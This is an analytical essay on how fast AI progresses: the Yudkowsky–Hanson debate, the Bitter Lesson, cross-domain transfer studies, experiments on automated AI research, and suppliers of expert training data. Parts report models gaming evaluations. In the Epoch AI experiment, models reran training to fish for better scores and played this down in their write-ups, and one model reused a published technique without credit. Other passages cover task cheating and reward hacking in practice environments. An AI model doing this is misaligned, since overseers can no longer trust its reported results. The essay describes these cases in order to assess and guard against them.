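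Language models make Yudkowsky's test look less useful than it did in 2008. A model receives each word or word fragment as an arbitrary number, and it would learn just as much if a developer consistently swapped these numbers throughout the training text. Patterns in how people use words can therefore carry a great deal of knowledge, even when the words are meaningless to the program.

Yudkowsky was nevertheless right about Cyc's prospects. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post that scores the two men's predictions, points out that advanced AI systems don't need to import anything from Cyc. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might contain too little information or have it in the wrong form.

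Cyc's owner claimed that it had about 25 million entries by 2023. If each is worth ten words, four decades of work produced the equivalent of 250 million words, a tiny fraction of the text used to train a leading language model. So Cyc's failure shows that writing knowledge down by hand was far too slow, but AI may still need that knowledge.

Yudkowsky was just as dismissive of neural networks, the approach that replaced Cyc. Asked whether he was using them, he answered "emphatically not". He listed several proposals that he thought people favoured because they didn't want to work out how intelligence works. One was to enter a huge number of common-sense facts. Another was to run the best neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain, which is fairly close to what AI developers went on to do.

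### Whether AI systems would trade what they learn

Hanson expected AI systems to share knowledge, while Yudkowsky thought differences in design would prevent it. Yudkowsky pointed out that programmers could not buy a standard database of learned content to plug into a new chess program or data-mining tool. They found it easier to let each system learn from examples again.

Hanson replied that new technologies usually come in many incompatible forms before people settle on one. Early inventors tried steam-powered cars and sent post through pneumatic tubes. He thought that academic researchers neglected compatibility because they wanted to publish papers, and that commercial developers would care about it more. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical design.

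Yudkowsky suggested that a human baby grows up on raw data. Hanson replied that babies inherit a lot of information about which patterns to notice, and that parents then direct their babies' attention to useful ones. Yudkowsky agreed that a system needs good starting assumptions, but expected it to learn most of the rest. Hanson thought it would still have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". By "content" he meant anything that helps a mind focus its attention well, a much broader category than facts such as the capital of France.

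That definition makes Hanson's claim more plausible but harder to test. A trained neural network consists largely of numbers that determine what it attends to. If those numbers count as content, any successful AI has a lot of content, however it was acquired. To learn about the speed of AI progress, we have to ask how much of that content people must supply and how much work that takes.

### The Bitter Lesson

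The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton gave the best-known argument for general methods in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that the same pattern has recurred throughout the history of AI. Researchers build their own understanding of a field into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then slows, and eventually somebody overtakes them with a simpler method that uses much more computing power. He thinks the methods that benefit most from extra computing power are search, in which a program tries many possibilities, and learning.

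One of Sutton's examples is chess, where Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching an enormous number of positions. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. He describes similar reversals in Go and computer vision.

This might keep happening because computing keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a team builds expert knowledge into its program, and this helps as much as having eight times the computing power. If the computing a given budget buys doubles every two years, a rival with a general method catches up in six years. The knowledge is valuable for those six years, but the lack of it doesn't limit how good AI can eventually become. If computing stopped getting cheaper, however, the rival might never catch up. Sutton's argument therefore implies that AI progress depends less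 on experts in each field and more on the firms that make chips.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that people were still supplying knowledge. Engineers had designed image-recognition networks around the fact that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, and other people had labelled the training images by hand. Grandmasters also helped prepare the chess computer Deep Blue's opening moves, which supports his point. So Sutton's examples show that general methods can greatly reduce the expert knowledge a system needs, but several of those systems still used some human knowledge.

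### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, is the clearest evidence for Sutton's view. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that it also counted against Hanson's view. AlphaGo Zero had no handcrafted features, and it used one neural network instead of the earlier AlphaGo's two. DeepMind had also gone far ahead of everyone else without buying parts from a large market of specialised AI firms, which Yudkowsky thought it would have needed to do if Hanson were right.

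In about two years, Go programs went from being unable to threaten a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky said he would have lost money betting against such fast improvement. The program didn't need to redesign itself to improve this quickly, so very rapid progress was evidently possible without self-redesign.

Hanson thought this was very weak evidence. Computer scientists had long used simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. He expected a system that could do most of the work in an economy to need complicated combinations of many tools, and he didn't think finding another tool brought that system much closer.

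The amount of practice also matters. DeepMind's researchers reported that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, spending about 0.4 seconds on each move. At around 200 moves a game, this comes to nearly 400 million seconds of play, or three days' work for about 1,500 machines. A professional who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. AlphaGo Zero didn't need human knowledge because it could get almost unlimited practice, with a reliable result at the end of every game.

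Yudkowsky wrote that DeepMind's program ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs. That was enough to play a match, but training used far more computing power. He acknowledged that other firms might be unable to copy the program because they lacked TPUs, which suggests that a specialised part mattered. Google designs these chips itself but relies on other companies to manufacture them. DeepMind's lead was short, because about seven months later researchers at Facebook released an open-source program of the same kind that beat top professionals.

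Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system. He suggested that Hanson could still argue that the real world contains many facts that are hard to learn however fast you think, and that humans collected over centuries. He wanted people to write this assumption down and look for evidence against it. Reed's argument about missing practice data relies on a version of this assumption, and AlphaGo Zero is no test of it because everything there is to know about Go follows from the rules.

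### What language models did to both views

Large language models absorb human knowledge in bulk during pretraining, so nobody has to enter it fact by fact. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Yudkowsky's post some years later, said much of the post's argument also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. A standard design with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialised programs at their own tasks, without further training on them.

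GPT-3 used one general method to do many different things, which is evidence against Hanson's claim that AlphaGo Zero was just another narrow tool. It is also evidence against his "pure fantasy" remark, at least if raw text counts as raw data. But Hanson was right that AI would have to inherit a great deal from people. Yudkowsky was right that writing facts into a database would not produce such AI, but he was wrong about neural networks.

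Choosing the text still takes considerable skill. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that developers have to decide how much of the training material should be computer code and how much should be in languages other than English. Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model credits 18 people with work on the data, more than it credits for the architecture. But these were machine-learning researchers. Google didn't need to employ a chemist to teach the model chemistry, as Feigenbaum's colleagues would have done.

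### Scoring the 2008 predictions

The 2023 post asks whose view would have left a reader less surprised by the following fifteen years. These are its main verdicts:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Probably | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky, so far |
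| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will one project's improvements help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does the right design make human content unimportant? | Largely | No | Unclear |

The post's author thinks Hanson did a little better overall, but admits to having skimmed parts of the debate and possibly missed some predictions. The score also depends on how one divides the questions. Two of Hanson's three wins are about sharing, and counting them as one would make the score much closer.

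Several readers disputed the author's conclusion about sharing. The author had pointed out that nearly everyone now uses similar networks, and that developers can sometimes combine two models by averaging the numbers inside them. One reader replied that two separately trained language models can hardly exchange anything directly, and that developers usually train new models from scratch. Another cited experiments in which averaging worked for language models too, but only when the models had started from the same numbers and shared their early training.

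Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different things. Researchers share methods very easily, as Hanson predicted, and an improvement to the transformer can help with speech, images and text. What a particular model has learned is harder to transfer to another model, as Yudkowsky predicted. The ease of sharing methods probably matters more to whether one developer could get far ahead of the rest, because a rival with the same methods can train its own model.

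The verdict on computing power also drew objections. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a mind as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps on one from 1996. The post estimates that the computing used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, while better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result 44-fold. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 440,000-fold, of which computing power accounts for roughly 70 per cent on a logarithmic scale.

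One reader thought that researchers in 2008 would have got further with the 2017 transformer paper than with a shipment of modern chips. Another thought that the 44-fold figure overstated general progress in algorithms because it came from a single narrow test. Either way, better algorithms brought a substantial gain and more computing brought a larger one, so Yudkowsky clearly underestimated the need for hardware. An AI in a basement can devise a better algorithm, but it would need suppliers to get 10,000 times as many chips.

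The post also says that AI still needed human data to get started in two harder games, StarCraft II and Dota 2. This is true of DeepMind's StarCraft program, which first learned from recorded human matches. OpenAI's Dota program learned by playing against itself, but it still had human help, because its programmers had designed a detailed scoring system to guide it.

### Have developers gone back to expert systems?

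Developers now pay doctors, lawyers and accountants to write worked examples and practice tasks. In his December 2025 essay, Patel quotes Beren Millidge, who regards this as a large-scale return to the era of expert systems. In the 1970s experts helped turn their reasoning into rules, and now they write examples of it for a model to imitate. Millidge came to expect human-level AI slightly later because he took the need for so much of this work as a sign that the models still lacked some essential ability to learn.

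The comparison is a good one for the effort involved, because somebody still has to find the experts, get them to explain what they do, and discover where the system goes wrong. But a model can learn things from examples that it couldn't learn from rules. An accountant who corrects a set of books doesn't have to explain every decision, and the model may still pick up a pattern that the accountant never noticed. MYCIN's rule about Bacteroides, by contrast, was useful only when a case met its exact conditions.

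Whether the comparison holds depends on how much examples from one field improve a model's work in others. If examples of bookkeeping only improve bookkeeping, developers face Feigenbaum's problem again. If they also make the model more careful with contracts and invoices, each expert's work is much more useful than a set of MYCIN's rules. Sutton's pattern suggests that a more general method will eventually replace most of the examples, but it can't be used to predict when. In speech recognition, neural networks took decades to overtake the statistical methods that had won in the 1970s.

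### How quickly rivals catch up

The gap between the leading models and open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, gives a rough measure of how well developers keep their discoveries to themselves. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of AI ability.

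On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models. Several earlier open-weight models were also two to six months behind when they came out, including Meta's Llama 3.1 at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

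Epoch AI, using its own index, found that open models have been an average of four months behind the leading models since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests whose questions were private. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, so the shorter figures may understate the gap. Raschka notes that the leading companies may also have reached these scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

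One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The two models can have completely different designs, because the training requires only the stronger model's text, not its internal numbers. This gets around much of the obstacle that Yudkowsky described in 2008.

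In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory (2026) describes millions of requests to these models since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique but object to the use of proxies and shared accounts to break the American companies' terms. They believe distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and makes developing a leading model much faster and cheaper.

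Moonshot disagrees with the agencies about the source of its progress. It attributes the gains in its earlier Kimi K3 to original design changes, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary on K3.1 Pro. 佘 also reports that K3.1 Pro improved further after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. That is some evidence that Moonshot can make progress by itself, but it could have collected useful outputs before the defences improved. Both the agencies and Moonshot have an interest in having their own version believed, and neither version shows how long the gap would be without distillation.

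Distillation makes domain knowledge less of an obstacle for followers. If one developer pays a thousand accountants for examples, its rivals may get much of the benefit by training their own models on the finished model's answers. The leader still has to pay the accountants, so distillation does little to speed up progress in the best systems. It may slow that progress by making the investment less profitable.

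The short gap also supports Hanson's doubts about UberTool, an imaginary company that keeps its improvements secret until it can dominate the world. But a gap of months would be less reassuring if progress sped up. If AI started to improve seven times as fast, a developer three months behind would be behind by as much progress as now takes 21 months.

### How much a few cases can prove

Sutton describes four fields in which general methods overtook built-in knowledge: chess, Go, speech and vision. Laplace's rule of succession, used earlier in the biased coin example, gives a rough idea of how much to infer from so few cases. With four successes and no failures, the rule gives a probability of 5/6, or 83 per cent, that the next field will go the same way. But these cases aren't independent, because falling computing costs helped in all of them. If they count as only one case, the probability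 is 2/3. Sutton also chose fields in which the outcome was already clear, so even 2/3 may be too high.

A single case can refute a sweeping claim. AlphaGo Zero refutes the idea that an AI must learn from human experts before it can surpass them, and language models refute the idea that people must enter common sense by hand. But we can't use such cases, however many we collect, to predict how long the next field will take, because that depends on how much practice or written material the field offers.

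In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that seeing big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view. The transformer is a plausible example, because this one design change improved AI in many fields within a few years. However, Google's researchers published it, and other developers soon built on it. An innovation can therefore be big enough to count against Hanson's theory of intelligence without giving its inventors the lasting lead that Yudkowsky expected.

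The successes also all came in fields with plentiful data or clear feedback. Chess and Go programs can play as many games as needed, each with a definite result, and speech, vision and language systems had large collections of recordings, pictures or text to learn from. The successes are therefore weaker evidence about fields with few records and slow, unreliable feedback, such as hiring staff or running a company, where Reed expects the longest delays.

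## Experiments on transfer between domains and on automated research

Whether AI will need separate practice data for hiring or running a company depends on how far skills from other fields carry over. Researchers study this by training a model in one domain and testing it in several others. Most use small open-weight models, since few people outside the leading AI companies can experiment with how those companies' models are trained.

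### Maths, puzzles and tables

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used RL to train copies of two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They trained each copy on 3,000 problems from one of six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting a program's output without running it.

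The model improved at mathematics, programming and science even when it was trained on other domains, but it improved at the other three mainly when it was trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues think this is because of pretraining. Qwen's pretraining data contained a lot of maths and code, so further training in almost any domain brought out abilities it already had, but the data contained few logic puzzles, so it still had to learn how to solve them.

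The gap can be very large on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. Two 7-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained on maths scored 1 or less out of 100, while Guru-7B, which Cheng and colleagues trained in all six domains, scored 39. But the test gives partial credit, so scores near zero suggest that the maths models often failed to produce a usable answer, and some of the gap may have little to do with logic.

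Even questions about tables may be too broad a category to treat as a single domain. Guru-7B practised on two collections of such questions. On one of them, HiTab, it scored 74 per cent, against 54 for Open-Reasoner-Zero, one of the maths models. On FinQA, a collection about companies' financial reports that Guru-7B had not practised on, it scored 35 per cent and the maths model scored 38. The two models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it gives little reason to think that practice with some tables makes a model good at all of them.

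In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open-weight models that did well in maths. They calculated a Transferability Index by dividing each model's relative gain in other domains by its relative gain in maths. Gains in maths carried over to other domains in some models but not others. Because the models differed in size and training data, the team also trained Qwen3-14B on the same maths problems using either RL or imitation of worked solutions. RL mostly preserved or improved the model's other abilities, while imitation often damaged them. This suggests that gains from expert demonstrations may transfer less well than gains from graded practice, though the team trained only on maths.

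Both studies tested transfer without letting the models use tools, as *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) points out. This makes them less informative about office work, where a bookkeeper, for example, spends most of the day using software.

### Practice in a simulated shop

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, trained GLM 4.6 to use software in a simulated online shop for computer parts. The model has 357 billion parameters, far more than Qwen2.5. It practised on 1,000 customer-support tasks, in which it could look up orders, process returns and check whether parts fit together.

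Some mistakes that models make in this shop have nothing to do with computer parts. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product, using a search tool that returned at most ten results at a time. It received ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list. A model that learned to request the next page of results could apply that habit in almost any office job.

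*AgentMercury* (2026) goes further by having an AI agent build the practice environments. Training in these environments raised the average score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, from 12.3 to 15.7 on office tasks it had not practised. The table shows some of the gains from both experiments.

| Training | Test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated shop (GLM 4.6) | New tasks in the same shop | 11.4 |
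| Simulated shop (GLM 4.6) | Customer service for another retailer | 7.4 |
| Simulated shop (GLM 4.6) | Long tasks in 32 software applications | 6.8 |
| Simulated shop (GLM 4.6) | Issuing several software commands at once | 4.5 |
| AI-built tasks (Qwen3.5-4B) | Workplace chat | 5.9 |
| AI-built tasks (Qwen3.5-4B) | Human resources | 2.2 |
| AI-built tasks (Qwen3.5-4B) | IT support | 1.0 |
| AI-built tasks (Qwen3.5-4B) | Hybrid workflows | 0.2 |

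GLM 4.6's gains outside the shop were roughly 40 to 65 per cent of its gain inside the shop. Points on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but this is much more transfer than we would expect if every workplace needed its own training from scratch. The tests all involve office software, so they don't show that practice in a shop would help with negotiating or managing people.

Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells such environments, and they suggest that realism and expert-written grading helped the skills to spread. Their experiment can't show this because they didn't train the same model in a cheaper, less realistic shop. The 11-point gain also amounts to only about 17 more passes on 150 test tasks. *AgentMercury* is more of a threat to Surge's business because it suggests that AI can write some useful practice material itself, though a model that scores 15.7 still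 does office work poorly.

### When practice makes a model worse

Training in one domain can also make a model worse in others. *Gym-V* (2026) describes an experiment with six kinds of image-based task. Training on geometry helped least with the other kinds and lowered scores on some of them. According to the paper, a model may learn a default strategy that works in the training tasks but is wrong elsewhere. Training on one game usually did little for others, and training on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely, made the model worse at the number puzzle 2048.

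The order of training also matters. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained on science and then on maths scored 12.9 points lower in science than one trained on science alone. The paper also confirms the earlier finding about logic. On one test, a model scored about 97 per cent after training on logic, but only about 30 per cent after training on maths or science.

Cheng and colleagues found that harder practice can widen such gaps. They trained the smaller Qwen model either on a full range of maths problems or mostly on the hard ones:

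| Test | All maths problems | Mostly hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| AMC (easier competition maths) | 52.1 | 58.4 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 82.3 | 73.1 |
| HiTab (tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| MultiHiertt (harder tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 |

The model got better at competition maths and worse at writing short programs. A developer that trains a model only for the most impressive results in one field could therefore make it worse in others. Mixing the domains largely prevented this. A model trained on 3,000 problems from each of the six domains did about as well in each as a model specialised in that domain, and sometimes better. But this still required somebody to collect problems from every domain.

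### Do these results apply to the largest models?

Small experiments could understate transfer for two reasons. A leading model is pretrained on more text, so if Cheng and colleagues are right about pretraining, fewer fields will be unfamiliar to it. Developers also train on thousands of environments, while *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trains agents in one environment at a time because few public ones exist. A strategy that works only in FrozenLake is less likely to survive training on a thousand different games.

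Small effects might also add up. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of office work, and practice in any one closes 1 per cent of the model's remaining gap to a competent worker in each of the others. Nobody would notice so small an effect in a single experiment. But after 100 simulated workplaces, the gap in a job the model had never practised would be 37 per cent of its original size, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. After 300 it would be 5 per cent, and developers could probably skip most of the other 700. However, if every workplace teaches the same few habits, such as asking for the next page of results, the benefit will stop once the model has learned them.

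Small experiments could equally overstate transfer. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of a set of maths problems but scores only 45 per cent because it puts a quarter of its answers in a form that the grader can't read. If practice on logic puzzles teaches it to format answers properly, its maths score rises to 60 per cent even though it has learned no maths. A leading model already formats its answers correctly, so it wouldn't improve in this way. Cheng and colleagues took precautions against this, such as training until scores levelled off. But they also cite experiments in which random or deliberately wrong rewards, which can't have taught the models any maths, raised maths scores, especially in Qwen models.

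The evidence on model size is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found almost the same pattern of transfer in their 32-billion-parameter model as in their 7-billion-parameter one. On zebra puzzles, though, the larger model kept solving more when it had more tries, while the smaller one stopped improving at about 32 tries. This suggests that the larger model learns better from direct practice, not that it transfers better. A developer could test transfer properly by leaving one profession out of a leading model's practice tasks and measuring how well the model does that profession's work.

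### Can AI discover a better way to train?

If transfer stays weak, a better learning method could make up for it, and Forethought expects automated researchers to find one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether current models can make even one such discovery. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, that had never seen the SDPO paper. It cut off their internet access, gave each 3,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs) and asked for a new technique that would beat a strong existing one.

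Epoch AI measured each result as a share of the improvement made by the human technique, SDPO. For example, if the existing technique scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new technique that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15 per cent of the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent, which allows for its technique making training much slower. A generous reading that ignores the slowdown gives 35 per cent. Owen's full report (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2 per cent, effectively no improvement.

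Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its final write-up. A person would therefore have to check everything these models reported, which would take up some of the time that automation should save.

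Newer models that had probably read the SDPO paper during pretraining did better but still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the technique without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after some failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Like the engineers with Polanyi's imported bulb machine, these models had the design but couldn't get the full result from it.

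The experiment covers only one technique, which the human researchers published because it worked. Most researchers with 3,000 hours of GPU time wouldn't have discovered SDPO either, so the models' failure to match it doesn't prove that they are worse than a typical researcher. Anthropic also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities at frontier AI research, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

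### Two questions without a scoreboard

In Epoch AI's experiment, a model could measure how well its technique worked. Kirgis and colleagues studied research where progress is harder to judge. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tabular data differ from a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and GPUs for experiments. The human researchers then graded each agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

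They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including repairing faulty GPU setups and running hundreds of experiments. The agents' initial ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches in its first 14 hours, rejected them all, and spent most of the remaining time arguing that the detector it was looking for couldn't exist.

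The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. In about fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a paper and found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use them as graders in RL and would need fewer human experts. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer would accept a good one.

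The agents handled the engineering better than expected. Most of the collaborators surveyed before the experiment had predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors. But the agents lacked a sense of when evidence is strong enough and when to start again, which researchers usually learn from supervisors and failed projects. This looks a lot like tacit knowledge, though Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the underlying problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of an idea.

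Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Two members of the core team, Kapoor and Narayanan, are also well-known sceptics of runaway AI progress, and the paper discusses how that might have biased it. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, except that this agent spent all its money in about two days instead of leaving most of it unused.

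### Research that comes with a score

AI does much better when it can try many changes and immediately see which ones help. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) describes a contest to train an image-recognition network to 94 per cent accuracy as quickly as possible on one GPU, in which Fable 5 set a new record. Each training run lasts only seconds, so a model can test a great many variations. SDPO also had a clear score, but each test of a new technique took far more compute.

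In a more practical example, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that, after a brief instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol found training settings for a smaller model, chose the GPUs and ran the training. An OpenAI employee later qualified the claim. Saving researchers this kind of work is valuable, but the work doesn't require a new idea.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured how much a better model helps a human researcher. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot on one task with a measurable goal, and it did not measure how people would have done without AI.

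In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to keep making AI systems more efficient, because efficiency is easy to measure. They don't expect this to cause explosive progress if other parts of research remain slow. That conclusion depends on how much of AI progress can be measured with a score. For example, a pretraining team can measure whether a change helps its model predict text. But the team still has to judge which experiments should get a large share of its chips, and a bad choice can waste weeks.

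High scores also need checking. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated the length of task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

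By November 2026 there were stronger models than those in the Epoch AI and Kirgis experiments. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), METR calls that model a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thinks it unlikely that the model can fully automate AI research. METR has also studied how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

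### Marketing copy by software developers

Like agents that can't tell good research from bad, people who use AI outside their own field have trouble judging the quality of the work. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) describes an experiment at IG, a British financial technology company. Web analysts, who regularly write articles for the company's site, took part alongside marketing specialists and a group of data scientists and software developers. Everyone had to outline an article and then write it, some with access to the company's AI tools and some without.

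The web analysts produced clearly better outlines than the other groups without AI, but the differences disappeared when the groups used it. With AI's help, the marketing specialists could also write articles as good as the analysts', but the data scientists and developers could not. They edited the drafts like technical documentation, shortening the text and deleting requests for the reader to act. One data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing, and to not understanding what the AI was doing.

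So the AI had supplied useful marketing knowledge, and people who didn't recognise it took it out. An experiment that also graded the unedited drafts could show whether the technologists' edits made them worse. If so, the limit in this case was the user's expertise, and a firm could avoid it by using the AI's drafts unedited. Candelon and Bojinov also don't say how large the differences were. Failing to detect a difference between two groups doesn't prove that they performed equally well, especially if the groups were small.

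## The market in expert knowledge and practice tasks

The data scientist who padded an article with "random stuff" couldn't judge whether the result was good marketing. Training a model to make such judgements requires a standard from somebody who knows the field, and AI developers often buy that standard from specialised suppliers. The suppliers' prices and revenues are some evidence of how scarce expert knowledge is, though many of the figures come from people with something to sell.

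### Staffing agencies that became data suppliers

Mercor started in 2023 as an automated staffing agency that found overseas software engineers for startups. *Feeding the machine* (2025), an article by Josh Dzieza and Hayden Field for The Verge, reports that in early 2024 Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 engineers because AI developers wanted to teach their chatbots to code. Scale was then one of the few well-known sellers of training data. When the recruits complained about missed pay, Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody decided to bypass Scale and work directly with AI developers.

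Several competitors also began with a list of people. Handshake, for example, started as a job site for students. 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), a Chinese profile of the company, uses the example of a petroleum engineer to explain its new AI training business. The public internet has very little information about how such an engineer combines well data, old files and specialist software to decide what to do next. Handshake finds someone who has done the job, recreates the files and software, and has that person design tasks and scoring criteria.

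Other firms specialise in building the simulated software. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 of them, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.) One of them, Deeptune, had copied hundreds of office applications before Mercor bought it in July 2026. Mercor had already bought another environment builder, Sepal AI, in February (Orrick, *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI*, 2026).

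*Mercor to acquire Deeptune* (Foody, 2026) argues that RL can now teach a model almost any task that people can define and score, so the shortage has moved to the environments where models practise. Foody had a commercial interest in this argument as the founder of Mercor. He had also invested in Deeptune three months earlier, and *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) quotes him as saying that a future acquisition was his main motivation for investing.

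The business has grown fast. Mercor's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from $500 million in September 2025 to $2 billion in June 2026. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to a financial document described by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91 per cent of that came from model developers, and about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. The annualised revenue of Handshake's AI business rose from $150 million in November 2025 to around $1 billion in August 2026, but it pays 60 to 70 per cent of this to experts.

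Suppliers can also collapse quickly. The Australian company Appen, which sold labelled data to an earlier generation of AI developers, was worth $4.3 billion in August 2020. Five customers provided 80 per cent of its revenue. By the end of 2025 it had lost 97 per cent of its value.

### One task, from the accountant to the training run

The law firm in *APEX-Accounting* had recorded $23,500 of recoverable fees as an ordinary expense, and the model didn't notice. A developer might find that its model often makes this kind of mistake and order a practice task to correct it.

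An accountant and an engineer designing a practice task first have to think of one that is hard enough. In *What working at Mechanize is like*, Mechanize warns new engineers that their first ideas will probably be too easy and advises them to make the task ten times harder. It prefers tasks that are hard for several reasons. For example, the accountant might spread the fees over four months, put the agreement about them in an addendum, and add a simulated partner who explains an odd payment only if asked.

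Next, the engineer builds a copy of an accounting program for the model to use. A researcher at one AI developer told Barber and Denain that many suppliers have an AI hastily write buggy imitations of websites, and that these are useless for training. If the search box in the copied accounting program missed half the invoices, the model might learn not to use search boxes.

The grader takes longer to build. A short program can check whether $23,500 has moved to the right account, but it can't judge the model's explanation to the partners, so the accountant writes a rubric, a list of criteria that another AI model applies. One of OpenAI's medical rubrics, about an unresponsive neighbour, gives credit for advice to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and has 16 more criteria. Rubric writers told Dzieza and Field that one rubric can easily take ten hours. Mechanize combines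 tests with rubrics because each has a drawback. Tests are reliable but require instructions that specify exactly what to produce, while an AI grader is flexible but may give the same work different scores.

The engineer then has to check for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. In a programming task, the model might look through the project's later history and copy the correction a human made. In the law-firm task, it could enter a lump sum that makes the total right without working out which client owes what. If the grader checked only the total, RL would make the model do this more often. So the engineer adds a check of each client's account, runs the models again and reads what they did. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to such tricks as the most important sign of quality.

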